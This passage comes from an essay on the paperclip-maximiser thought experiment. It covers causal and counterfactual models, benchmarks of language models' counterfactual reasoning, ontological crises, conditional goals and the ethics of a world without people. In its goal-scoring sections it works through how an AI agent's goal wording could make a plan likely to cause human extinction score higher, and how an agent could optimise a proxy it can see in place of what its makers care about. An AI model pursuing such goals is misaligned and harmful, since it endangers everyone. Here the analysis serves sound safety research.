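An invented medical example by Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure.

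An observer would see that 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't, and may conclude that it works. But if a health official gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looked good because doctors were giving it to the people it helped. Using the three steps, we can also calculate that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. No trial could measure that figure, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have died. Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that we also can't re-run an experiment on living subjects who have had a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

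A complete structural causal model determines the answers to questions at all three levels. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, for almost every such model, other models give the same answers to every question at one level but different answers to some questions at the next level up. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

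Experiments can sometimes determine every counterfactual about a pair of variables, for instance when one simply copies a coin flip. But observations alone never fully determine what experiments would show. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two models that generate identical observed data, in which treatment and recovery look like independent coin flips. In one model the treatment does nothing, while in the other, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

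A third factory model, C, shows how doing differs from imagining. Let the noise be +10 or −10 with equal probability, and let output be 100 + noise when people exist but 100 − noise when they don't. (Perhaps warm weather speeds up the machines when somebody is there to cool them and slows them down otherwise.) If we could remove humanity repeatedly and count the clips each time, we would get 90 clips half the time and 110 the other half under both B and C. So even this impossible experiment could not distinguish the two models. But for yesterday, B predicts 110 clips without people, while C predicts 90.

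The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the lower level, which would include how output varies with H. The agent in the factory knows less than that, because it has no observations with H at 0. But Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of the field consists of working out which conclusions about interventions follow from observations combined with assumptions, such as which variables can affect which.

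### What a capable agent must already know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must model the world, rather than only learn good habits, if it is to choose well when told how its environment has changed and given no further practice. They measure how well it chooses by its regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable.

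If the agent has zero regret after every change in a large class, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences its utility. If its regret is small, we can reconstruct an approximate model, with errors that shrink in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with a good approximate causal model can use it to find choices with low regret.

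The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the agent has to pick a small or a large crate for the day's clips, and we tell it that people will disappear with probability *p*. An agent that relies on model B will choose the large crate whatever *p* is. One that relies on model A will switch to the small crate once *p* is high enough, and from the switching point we can infer something about the output it expects without people. Richens and Everitt ask many such questions, with many mixtures of changes, and recover the whole model from the answers.

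Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't make random decisions there to see what happens, so if she does well from the start, she must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

If the paperclip agent would choose the right crates after people vanished, and after all the other changes in the class, then the result implies that it must already have the right model. The result doesn't show whether an agent that has spent its life among people has that model. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify, and so can't generalise in the way such a model would allow. Their theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This assumption holds for choosing a crate but not for the expansion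 plan, though they expect that the proofs would extend to such cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace new conditions with new goals. Their agent lives in an environment with a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent about different goals can estimate each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

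√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose an agent handles sequences of 51 sub-goals and succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with a true probability of 50%, the formula gives a maximum error of about 11 percentage points. For a transition with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the maximum error is about 7 in 1,000, so the estimate could be anything from zero to 8 in 1,000. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited foresight or skill doesn't need to learn about rare transitions. An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need to learn any transition probabilities.

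They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

A theorem about what general agents must know does not cover a world without people. It assumes that the agent observes its environment fully, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. Extinction violates the last assumption, because no sequence of actions leads back to a world with people. Pursuing many goals in one environment also takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Richens and colleagues construct a case where an agent performs perfectly on every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Likewise,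 an agent could excel at every task we set it today without knowing whether output depends on us.

Anybody trying to predict the agent faces the same uncertainty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment and picks those it expects to be best. They ask what an observer can infer about its choices in a new environment. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and its designers want to use it on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at a new level. Two internal models fit everything the system has done so far. In one, the average outcome for the new patients, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.2 with the first treatment and 0.8 with the second. In the other, it would be 0.8 with the first and 0.4 with the second.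 The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive a test for when an observer can rule out at least one of a system's possible decisions under a new condition. The observer calculates a quantity from the system's past behaviour, and can rule out a decision only if the quantity is above zero. The quantity approaches −1 as the condition's frequency in training approaches zero. "No humans exist" is about as rare in training as a condition can be, so an observer could not rule out any decision from past behaviour alone.

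### Can language models carry out the three steps?

Choosing the right model is difficult, and so is calculating correctly with it. Researchers have recently tested whether language models can do the calculation. A system that skips the first step will make a recognisable mistake, such as answering 50 instead of 60 when we give it model A and yesterday's output.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests models on counterfactual questions posed through computer code. It scores their written reasoning for planning (whether it goes through abduction, intervention and prediction in order) and for execution (whether the computation is correct). Larger models computed more accurately but were no better at abduction. Training on worked examples helped, but when the questions were more complex than those in training, the trained models' planning scores dropped substantially, and many of them used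 shortcuts that avoided the counterfactual question. This suggests that they had learned to imitate an abduction step without learning when or why to take one.

*CounterBench* (2025) compares two ways of using a language model on several types of counterfactual question. One relies on a solver. The other guides the model through extracting the facts, abduction, action and forward inference, and lets it go back when a check fails. The average scores were:

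| Language model | With a solver | With guided steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Babbage-002) | 47.9 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 49.6 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.2 | 79.9 |

Guidance made a large difference to GPT-4o mini, which scored between 76.5 and 82.8 with it, depending on the type of question. It didn't help the two oldest models, so knowing the order of the steps isn't enough for a model that can't carry them out. All four models are old by 2026 standards, so their scores don't show the limits of current systems.

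*AbductionBench* (2026) tests newer models on a task related to the first step, finding the best explanation of what happened. On one set of questions with a single correct choice, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 88.0% when it answered directly and 93.3% when it reasoned step by step. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0% and 93.3%, and the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B scored 70.0% and 78.0%. The average over all the models tested and both ways of answering was 84.5%. Picking a plausible explanation is easier than recovering an exact hidden quantity and using it in another scenario, so these scores don't measure how well the same models would do on all three steps.

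The experiment closest to the factory example is in *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025). It uses an artificial linear regression task, where outcomes follow a straight-line relationship plus noise. To predict what the outcome would have been under a different input, the language model has to infer the noise from the observed case and add it to the new prediction, just as we carried the 10 extra clips from yesterday into the world without people. *Counterfactual reasoning* found that language models could do this. Their performance depended on the depth of the network, the variety of its training data and self-attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of the input to each other.

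A perfect score on any of these counterfactual tests would show that a system can get 60 from model A and 110 from model B. The tests provide the mechanism, or examples from which to infer it, but the factory's records contain neither for a day without people.

### Altering the planner's problem

Planning programs have reasoned about situations that have not occurred from the start. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which a planning task consists of a set of possible facts, an initial state, some actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. The program can therefore calculate the state that would follow from any sequence of actions, including states nobody has ever seen, and search for a sequence that reaches the goal.

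Any mistake in the action descriptions carries over into such a program's plans. Suppose the action "run the wire feeder" needs an operator, but the programmer left that out because there had always been one. Every plan the program has made so far will have worked, but if it is asked for a plan in a world without people, it will still include the wire feeder. Leaving out the precondition amounts to using model B where model A is correct.

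Pozanco and colleagues use "counterfactual reasoning" to mean changing the planning task itself to see what would become possible, which differs from Pearl's three steps. They survey programs that do this. Their running example is a truck that has to deliver two packages across a road network. A planner could calculate how much cheaper the deliveries would be with a second truck or a new road. It could also identify in advance which changes in the initial facts would allow a better plan, and then watch for them. For instance, if the truck is cut off from the network, the planner could watch for any new road to the truck's location.

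Very few existing programs can change more than one element of the task, such as both the actions and the goals. Programs that repair a faulty set of actions alter or remove existing actions but don't invent new ones. There is also little work on comparing possible changes to find which would help most. A factory planner facing the loss of its operators would need all three abilities, because its options might include building a machine to load the wire, finding a route that avoids hand-loading, or settling for fewer clips.

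To settle for less, an agent has to change its goal. Pozanco and colleagues suggest that if the truck burns more fuel than expected, it might deliver only one package, or leave both at an intermediate location. In earlier work, the same three researchers select a new goal by weighing its distance from the original, its fit with the actions already taken and the resources needed to achieve it. Someone has to choose those weights and define what makes two goals close. Leaving both packages at an intermediate location is a sensible compromise only if the customers can collect them there.

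## Does a goal of making paperclips still apply when nobody can use them?

An agent could predict every detail of a world without people and still not know how many paperclips that world contained. Suppose its factories have made 10 million bent wires, and no people or paper are left. Petersen asked whether such objects still count as paperclips. To answer, the agent needs to know what its goal counts as a paperclip. Inspecting the wires more closely won't help, because their shape, size and strength aren't in dispute.

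### What makes something a paperclip

The simplest answer is to define a paperclip by its shape. If a paperclip is a length of steel wire bent into three curves, all 10 million objects count, and they would count even on a planet that had never had people. This definition also includes Petersen's 20-nanometre clips and the ones that snap at first use. A programmer could exclude those by setting a minimum size and strength, but she would choose the limits based on what it takes to hold paper, so the definition would still depend on function.

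A definition by function might require only that a paperclip could hold paper, meaning that it would grip a few sheets if somebody slid them in. We judge this counterfactual by worlds where there is somebody to do the sliding, so it stays true of a working clip after everyone has died. Or the definition might require that the clip was made for holding paper, just as a chair that nobody has ever sat in is still a chair because a carpenter made it for sitting on. By that standard, clips made by a stationery company would always count, but clips that a maximiser made only to raise its total might not, since nobody meant them to hold anything.

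Petersen's suggestion that a clip needs a fighting chance of being useful is more demanding. With no people and no paper, the chance is zero, so none of the 10 million clips count. Clips that counted before the last user died no longer do, though the clips themselves haven't changed. An agent with this goal would have a reason to keep some people and some paper, but perhaps not many. One clerk with one sheet of paper could give every clip a small chance of being used, and somebody would have to decide how small a fighting chance can be.

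The programmer could avoid defining a paperclip by scanning one and telling the agent to maximise things like it. Petersen objects that the programmer would still have to specify how they should be alike, which could include their history or even the dust on their surface. More examples would rule out the dust, but they all come from a world with people in it, so ordinary clips share both a shape and the fact that somebody could use them. The examples can't show which of these similarities matters, just as the factory's production records couldn't show how much of its output depended on people.

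Petersen concludes that even a slightly abstract goal has too many details to program in advance, so the agent would have to learn them. He draws on specificationism, the view that practical reasoning partly consists in filling in a vague aim until it fits with everything else the agent believes and wants. For example, an agent that believes there is no such substance as phlebotinum can't coherently aim to make paperclips out of it. Similarly, an agent that expects nobody to survive can't coherently aim at clips for people to use. It could restore coherence by dropping the plan that kills everyone, or by deciding that unused clips will do. (Petersen argues that a superintelligence reasoning in this way would probably become ethical, but that is a claim about which goals it would end up with.)

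### When the agent's model changes

People define an agent's goal in terms of a model of the world, and the agent may later replace that model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model recognises. In the paper's example, an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it can no longer work out how good any state is.

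One way around this problem is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same meaning whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this because we want the agent to change the world, and the readings are only a proxy that it may learn to manipulate. In Petersen's paperclip example, an agent rewarded for camera images of a big pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs.

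de Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁, and let U₀ be the utility function that the programmers defined on the states of O₀. A translation φ takes each state *s* of O₁ and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state *t* of O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × U₀(*t*), summing over all old states *t*.

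De Blanc finds φ by comparing the two models' predictions of how an action changes the state and what the agent will then sense. Suppose we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. If the translation is good, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when we start with a state from the old model. His program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that minimizes the total mismatch.

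He tested this on a small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and it split the middle position almost evenly between the two old interior positions (0.503 and 0.496). The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most of us would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would have given the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle position, which the programmers had never considered, a utility of 0.503.

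A clip with nobody to use it might get partial credit in the same way. Suppose the old model has a single state for clips, "clip supplied", and the new model distinguishes clips that somebody could use from clips that nobody could. The unusable clip looks the same to a camera but never holds a document. Depending on which predictions get more weight, the translation could match it to a clip, to scrap wire or partly to each. The method finds the closest match in behaviour, which may not be what the makers cared about. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

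He also mentions a problem that seems closer to the case of a world without humans. The agent might have a single, correct model of the world, but its programmers might have assigned utilities to only some of the states in it, so the agent would have to extend them to the rest. For example, an agent could model human extinction correctly even though its programmers had specified only what paperclips are worth in a working office.

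AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of an AI safety research podcast, treats both problems together. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether Armstrong's ideas were meant only for an agent that learns something new about how the world works, or also for one that goes somewhere slightly different. Armstrong replied that these cases lie on a continuum, with changes of ontology at one end. He calls the common problem model splintering. A concept or rule works in one model because certain features occur together there. When those features no longer occur together, it is unclear how to apply the concept or rule. While people are around, "supplying a paperclip" means both producing an object of the right shape and giving somebody something to use, but once no people are left, the agent can do only the first.

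Armstrong adds that a concept can sometimes be extended in one clear way, sometimes in several, and sometimes in a mixture. "Supplying a paperclip" seems to have at least two extensions, because counting shapes and counting uses both fit everything the factory has done so far. He recommends being cautious in such cases or asking people what they want. The paperclip agent would have to ask before it expanded, because nobody would be left to answer afterwards.

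Asking may not be enough, because of what the AI researcher John Wentworth calls the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that shows him snapshots of different possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. He probably won't notice it unless the AI already knows that it matters and points it out, so he will rank that world level with an otherwise similar one. His ranking depends on what he can see, even though he cares about what is actually happening. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* adds that much of what people value, such as someone else's experience of happiness, can't be observed at all.

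A little algebra shows how this affects the factory. Suppose its owner cares about the number of clips in use, *u*, but sees only the number shipped, *s*. For any shipment she can work out the expected number in use:

*v*(*s*) = E[*u* | *s*].

An agent that maximises *v* makes the same choices as one that maximises *u*, provided both use the same account of how shipments lead to use. If people use every clip they receive, *v*(*s*) is *s*, and nobody could tell from the agent's behaviour whether it was maximising *u* or *v*. Once the people are gone, the number in use is zero however many clips the agent ships, but an agent that still applies the formula *v*(*s*) = *s* will give itself a score of 10 million. To prevent this, the owner would have to make the agent pursue a quantity that she never observes and that its model of the world may not represent.

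### Goals that lapse

Suppose we have settled that only clips in use count. The agent might want people to have clips, or it might want this only on condition that there are people. In *Desires* (2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue that every desire has an object and a condition. If I want an ice cream later, provided I still feel like one, the object is the ice cream and the condition is that I still feel like one. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied or frustrated, depending on whether I get the ice cream. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, much as a conditional bet is off when its condition isn't met. An unconditional desire has a condition that always holds.

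In a blog post, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell warns that it is tempting to treat every desire as conditional. Somebody who wants tea on condition that there is sugar probably just wants tea with sugar. If there is no sugar, the desire is frustrated, because from that person's point of view something is missing. The same test applies to paperclips. If everyone dies, an agent that wants a world of people with paperclips has missed its aim, but an agent that wants people to have paperclips only if there are any people has not.

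Philosophers disagree about whether we need the category of cancelled desires. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) reports Liz Harman's suggestion that many desires that seem conditional are unconditional desires that the person hasn't thought through. For example, a child who wants to be a fireman assumes he will still want this as an adult. Chappell replies that treating the desire as conditional neatly explains why the child is no worse off if he grows up wanting something else.

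Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, makes a different objection. Shaw restates one of McDaniel and Bradley's arguments with the example of Tom, who wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway to please his host. What Tom wanted has come about, but it seems wrong to say that he has satisfied his earlier desire. Shaw answers that "satisfied" has several meanings, including that what Tom wanted has come true and that the desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating. Tom's desire had gone before he ate, so eating couldn't end it, and there is no contradiction. This seems a good account of appetites, but it helps little with machines. A paperclip agent has no hunger that could end normally, and its designers still have to decide how it should rank a world where the condition fails.

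A desire can be conditional on its own persistence. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of wanting to swim when the moon rises, which someone may want only if they still want to swim then. Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed, though he knows he will never see her again and the desire will fade. His clearest examples are desires about what happens after one's death. He wants Venice never to be destroyed, and since he doesn't expect an afterlife, this desire can't be conditional on his still having it.

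When no humans are left, the users' desires have ended but the agent's have not. Most of us want paperclips the way Parfit's swimmer wants to swim, only for as long as the desire lasts, so our deaths would leave no wish for more of them. A patron who had wanted a monument of paperclips to outlast humanity would be more like Parfit on Venice, whose wish does not depend on his still having it. An agent built to carry out people's wishes, including those of the dead, would have to know which wishes were meant to outlast the people who had them, but a maximiser with its own goal would not.

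The phrase "other things equal" can also add unstated conditions to a goal. In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright took a preference for one state over another to compare situations that are otherwise alike. On this reading, preferring more clips to fewer, other things equal, doesn't settle whether an agent favors the expansion plan, because the two plans also differ in whether people survive. In everyday speech the phrase can also mean "in normal circumstances", and a world without people is hardly normal. If the agent compares two worlds without people that differ only in their number of clips, its preference applies on the first reading but might not on the second.

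Computer scientists have had to decide when an artificial agent should give up a goal. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, describes a language called GOAL, in which an agent has separate databases of beliefs and goals. An agent can't have a goal that it believes is already true, so it loses each goal as soon as it believes it has achieved it. Otherwise the goal stays until the agent performs an explicit "drop" action. GOAL excludes goals that contradict themselves, but it doesn't automatically remove one that circumstances have made hopeless. If the goal is for customers to have their clips and all the customers have died, that goal stays in the database.

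In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 theory, an agent can hold a goal relative to a reason. It keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it, that it never can, or that the reason no longer holds. An agent that makes paperclips because customers want them would drop the goal on learning that there were no customers. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits Cohen and Levesque with a sharper formal account of the idea that an intention commits an agent over time. Ferreira also points out that a standing intention can lie dormant, which would suit a machine whose customers might come back.

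The wording of a condition can change what the agent pursues in unexpected ways. Under another of GOAL's axioms, anything a goal logically implies also becomes a goal if the agent doesn't believe it. The goal "there are people and they have clips" implies that there are people, so an agent that stopped believing people existed would gain the goal that they exist. Someone who wanted to stop the agent from making pointless clips might instead write "if there are people, they have clips", using the "if" of elementary logic. But that sentence is true when there are no people, so the agent would regard human extinction as achieving the goal.

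### Scoring the two plans

As before, the modest plan yields 1 million clips, and people are certain to remain and use them. The expansion yields 10 million clips, with a 5% chance that people remain and use them. Let utility be proportional to the number of clips that count.

An agent that counts all clips prefers the expansion, which makes 10 million, to the modest plan, which makes 1 million. An agent that counts only clips in use prefers the modest plan, because people have a 5% chance of surviving the expansion, which gives an expected 0.05 × 10 million = 0.5 million clips in use. It would prefer the expansion if that chance were above 10%.

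We know that an agent whose goal lapses without people prefers more clips in use to fewer if people exist. To know how it compares any of those outcomes with a world where the goal has lapsed, we need one more number. Chappell raises the same issue about desires in general, asking what a conditional desire involves beyond a preference among the cases where its condition holds. Bradley replies that a desire is "warmer", more like an urge, but that doesn't supply a number. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, sets out a logic in which an agent can compare the desirability of any two worlds it can't rule out, so it must rank any such world where its goal has lapsed among the others.

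Here are three ways to score that world, next to the two unconditional goals:

| What the agent counts | Modest plan | Expansion plan | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 1 million | 10 million | Expansion |
| Clips in use | 1 million | 0.5 million | Modest |
| Clips in use if people remain, with the cancelled case scored as zero | 1 million | 0.5 million | Modest |
| The same, with the cancelled case ignored | 1 million | 10 million | Expansion |
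| The same, with the cancelled case scored as equal to the modest plan's result | 1 million | 1.45 million | Expansion |

On this scale, a world full of people who have no clips scores zero. Giving the cancelled case a zero too may sound neutral, and Chappell says the obvious option for a utilitarian is to give cancelled desires no weight. However, the agent would then treat a lapsed goal as a completely frustrated one and choose exactly as if the condition weren't there.

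Ignoring the cancelled case means averaging only over cases where the goal applies. For the expansion, the only such case is the 5% chance that people survive and use 10 million clips, so the agent plans as though they were sure to survive. This method is harmless when the agent can't affect whether people survive, but here the agent's choice makes their deaths likely. If a meteor had the same chance of killing everyone under either plan, the cancelled case would add the same amount to both scores, and leaving it out wouldn't change which plan scored higher.

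In the last row, the expansion works like a bet that returns the stake if it is called off. The agent has a 5% chance of scoring 10 million and a 95% chance of scoring 1 million, so its expected score is 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45 million. Since the expansion can't score lower than the modest plan, the agent would prefer it if there were any chance that people survived.

More generally, if the cancelled case is worth *c* million clips in use, the expansion scores 0.5 + 0.95*c*, which exceeds the modest plan's score of 1 when *c* is above about 0.526. A comment on Chappell's post suggests that a conditional desire might imply preferring satisfaction to cancellation. That preference wouldn't be enough to protect anyone, because an agent could value the cancelled case at 0.9 million, less than the 1 million it would get by satisfying its goal under the modest plan, and the expansion would still score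 higher, at 1.355 million.

Some conditional goals would lead an agent to prefer extinction. Suppose people want 12 million clips in all, and the agent's goal is to leave as few requests unmet as possible. The modest plan leaves 11 million unmet. The expansion leaves 2 million unmet if people survive and none if they don't, for an average of 0.1 million. The agent would prefer the expansion to the modest plan, and it would prefer a plan that was certain to kill everyone to either of them.

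A goal that lapses when no people are left may give the agent no reason to keep people alive. The condition was meant to stop a machine from piling up useless paperclips, and it may do that, but it doesn't settle whether the machine will try to cause or prevent human extinction. Designers who want the agent to protect people would have to include human survival in its goal, forbid it from risking extinction, or score the outcome in which the goal lapses low enough that the agent avoids it. How low that score must be depends on the other plans available.

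### If nobody is left

Suppose the agent chose the expansion and nobody survived. It now has 10 million clips and can go on producing or stop.

If the machine counts the clips that exist, and a clip only has to have the right shape or be able to hold paper, it has the same reason to keep making them as before. It will stop only when it has a better use for the wire, such as building another factory. If a clip must have a realistic chance of being used, the machine's total has fallen from 10 million to zero, and making more won't raise it. The machine would do better to look for a way to bring back someone who could use them.

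If the goal counts clips in use, continuing and stopping both score zero, assuming that nobody can come back and that a robot fastening paper doesn't count as use. The agent is then indifferent unless it has some other preference. Even a slight preference for saving electricity will make it stop. Without any such preference, it may well continue because the machines are already running.

If the agent's goal has lapsed, the three ways of scoring a cancelled case no longer lead to different conclusions. Making another clip and stopping both score zero, or both score 1 million, or there is no case left to average over. Under all three, the agent has no reason to choose one option over the other. Cohen and Levesque's agent would drop the goal, but their rule doesn't specify what it should do next. A designer who wanted the factory to shut down would have to add that instruction.

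Suppose an agent prefers more paperclips to fewer, other things equal. It could not use that preference to choose between the original plans, but it can now if continuing and stopping would lead to worlds that differ only in their number of paperclips. It should then continue, unless "other things equal" meant "in normal circumstances", because then the preference would not apply to a world with no humans.

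The agent might also be working on somebody's behalf. Ferreira distinguishes delegated agents, which act under a mandate that somebody can revoke, from autonomous agents, which act under nobody's mandate, even if their goals came from outside. If a mandate ends when the last person holding it dies, a company's paperclip machine would become autonomous when its last customer died, and it would still have its old production target in memory.

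## By whose values should a world without people be judged?

We need some values to judge whether it would be good for a machine to go on making paperclips after the last human has died. We could use the values we actually hold and judge that world from outside, as we judge a society in a history book. Or we could use the values of whoever is living in the scenario.

Both methods give an answer for an ordinary scenario. If a town is considering a tramway, we can consult our own opinion of trams or predict what the townspeople would think of theirs. In a world without people, the second method has nobody's opinion to predict. We might then give that world no score or a score of zero, and as with a goal that has lapsed, the choice can decide which plan ranks higher. We can still judge the empty world by our own values, which could support any verdict, including that it is a tragedy but slightly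 less bad if the paperclips are well ordered.

The machine is still running, so there may also be a valuer left. If ranking worlds by their paperclips counts as valuing them, a planet of clips is extremely good by the second method. In an online discussion, *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, participants considered a choice between a universe where everything dies except a thinking paperclip maximiser and one where the maximiser dies too. One would keep the machine as a memorial, since people invented paperclips. Another pointed out that the machine would have desires and could satisfy them, so it might do well enough on some theories of welfare. A third thought a life of obsession with paperclips was not worth living, but accepted that this was a judgement by human standards.

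### Beauty that nobody sees

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that nothing is good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. He thought nobody would consider it rational to make nature beautiful if no human could ever contemplate it. He allowed that people may devote themselves to producing beautiful things without thinking about who will see them. But he expected them to agree, once they considered the alternatives clearly, that beauty is worth seeking only so far as it adds to human happiness or excellence. By the same reasoning, a factory manager can spend years trying to increase paperclip output without thinking about the people who use paperclips, but there is no point in making them once nobody is left to benefit.

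G. E. Moore (1903), in the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica*, replied that he did consider it rational. He asks us to imagine two worlds, one as beautiful as we can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other as ugly as possible, a single heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we ought to do what we could to produce it rather than the other.

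Moore needed only this one extreme case. If unseen beauty is ever better than unseen ugliness, Sidgwick's principle is false, and beautiful things add something to the goodness of every world that contains them, including worlds full of admirers. Moore accepted that the choice would practically never arise, and that in real life there is always something more worth pursuing than unseen beauty. *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) traces how Moore later changed his mind. Elsewhere in *Principia* he had already called the value of unseen beauty negligible beside that of someone's enjoying it. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience.

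Moore's method was to consider what each thing would be worth if it existed alone. We can apply it to the output of the expansion plan by comparing a dead planet that holds 10 million neat clips with one that holds the same steel as scrap. A slight preference for the clips is the kind of preference Moore appealed to. A participant in the online discussion proposed a similar pair of dead planets, one with copies of every museum and library on Earth buried in its core, where nobody will ever find them. One reply was that the planet with the museums was the better choice, all else being equal, but wasn't worth paying five dollars for.

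Someone can share these preferences and still reject Moore's conclusion. His ugly world contains everything that is most disgusting *to us*, and a species that thrived on filth might well choose it. We would expect to prefer the beautiful world if beauty is good in itself, but also if we merely want beauty to exist whether or not anyone sees it. Moore's comparison still relies on his readers' values, even though he removed the observers from both worlds.

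### The last man

Seventy years later, the philosopher Richard Routley turned the question into one about how a person should act. His last man survives the collapse of the world system and sets about killing every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley was attacking a principle he took to be central to Western ethics, that people should be free to do as they wish provided they don't harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man follows this principle, since there are no other people to harm. Routley thought the man still acts wrongly, and concluded that the principle is false.

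Routley added a second case because the wrong in the first might lie in the man's spite. In the second, radiation has made a large final generation infertile, and these last people have good motives. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, empty the seas of fish and replace the forests with plantations, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to keep themselves occupied. Routley held that they too behave badly.

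Lamb describes the early replies. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, accepted a version of the case for works of art. He thought that if everyone were doomed to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would regret it more if some outstanding pieces were to perish too. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction. Don Mannison, who declared that there are no values in a world without valuers, objected that the argument rests entirely on a feeling about the case and offers nothing to someone who lacks it. He added that a survey wouldn't help, because the argument has to show that one response is right, and a survey could show only that it is common. J. Baird Callicott said that he could not find any major European ethical system that condemned the last man.

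Robert Elliot thought preference utilitarianism, the theory that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, could show that the last man would wrong the dead who wanted the forests to survive. If Routley wants stands of mountain ash to exist in 2078, their existence then satisfies his preference, even if he is dead and feels nothing. Routley had already written that whether the blue whale survives shouldn't depend on what people happen to know about or see on television. Lamb adds that the last man has preferences too. He could arrange for the destruction to begin after his death, and it would satisfy his preference just as the surviving trees would satisfy Routley's.

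Elliot also replied to Mannison that even if things have value only because somebody values them, the valuer doesn't have to be alive at the same time as the thing. If it is enough that somebody, at some time, cares about wild forests, then the forests are still worth something after the last person dies. This modest assumption lets somebody who thinks that all value comes from valuers agree with Routley about the forests. It also raises the problem of what to say when valuers disagree. Lamb points out that if one person treasures a thing and another loathes it, this sort of theory implies either that the thing is both valuable and vile, or that it is valuable for one person and vile for the other.

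Routley briefly considered a different repair to the freedom principle, under which we mustn't do what would harm people *if* they were placed in the environment. Nicholas Rescher similarly held that an unseen sunset has aesthetic value because somebody placed in front of it would enjoy it. By that test, the 10 million idle clips have some value because someone who arrived with a stack of paper could use them. But the test makes their value depend on what they could do for people, and Lamb says it simply extends human self-preference into other possible worlds.

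None of this gives much support to a paperclip maximiser. If the last man left the forests alone and spent his final afternoon flattening paperclips, he would not seem to do anything wrong. Routley's case works because many of us care about animals and forests, but few of us care about paperclips. The case is evidence about which unobserved things matter to us, not evidence that whatever we leave behind has value.

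### Our values and our interests

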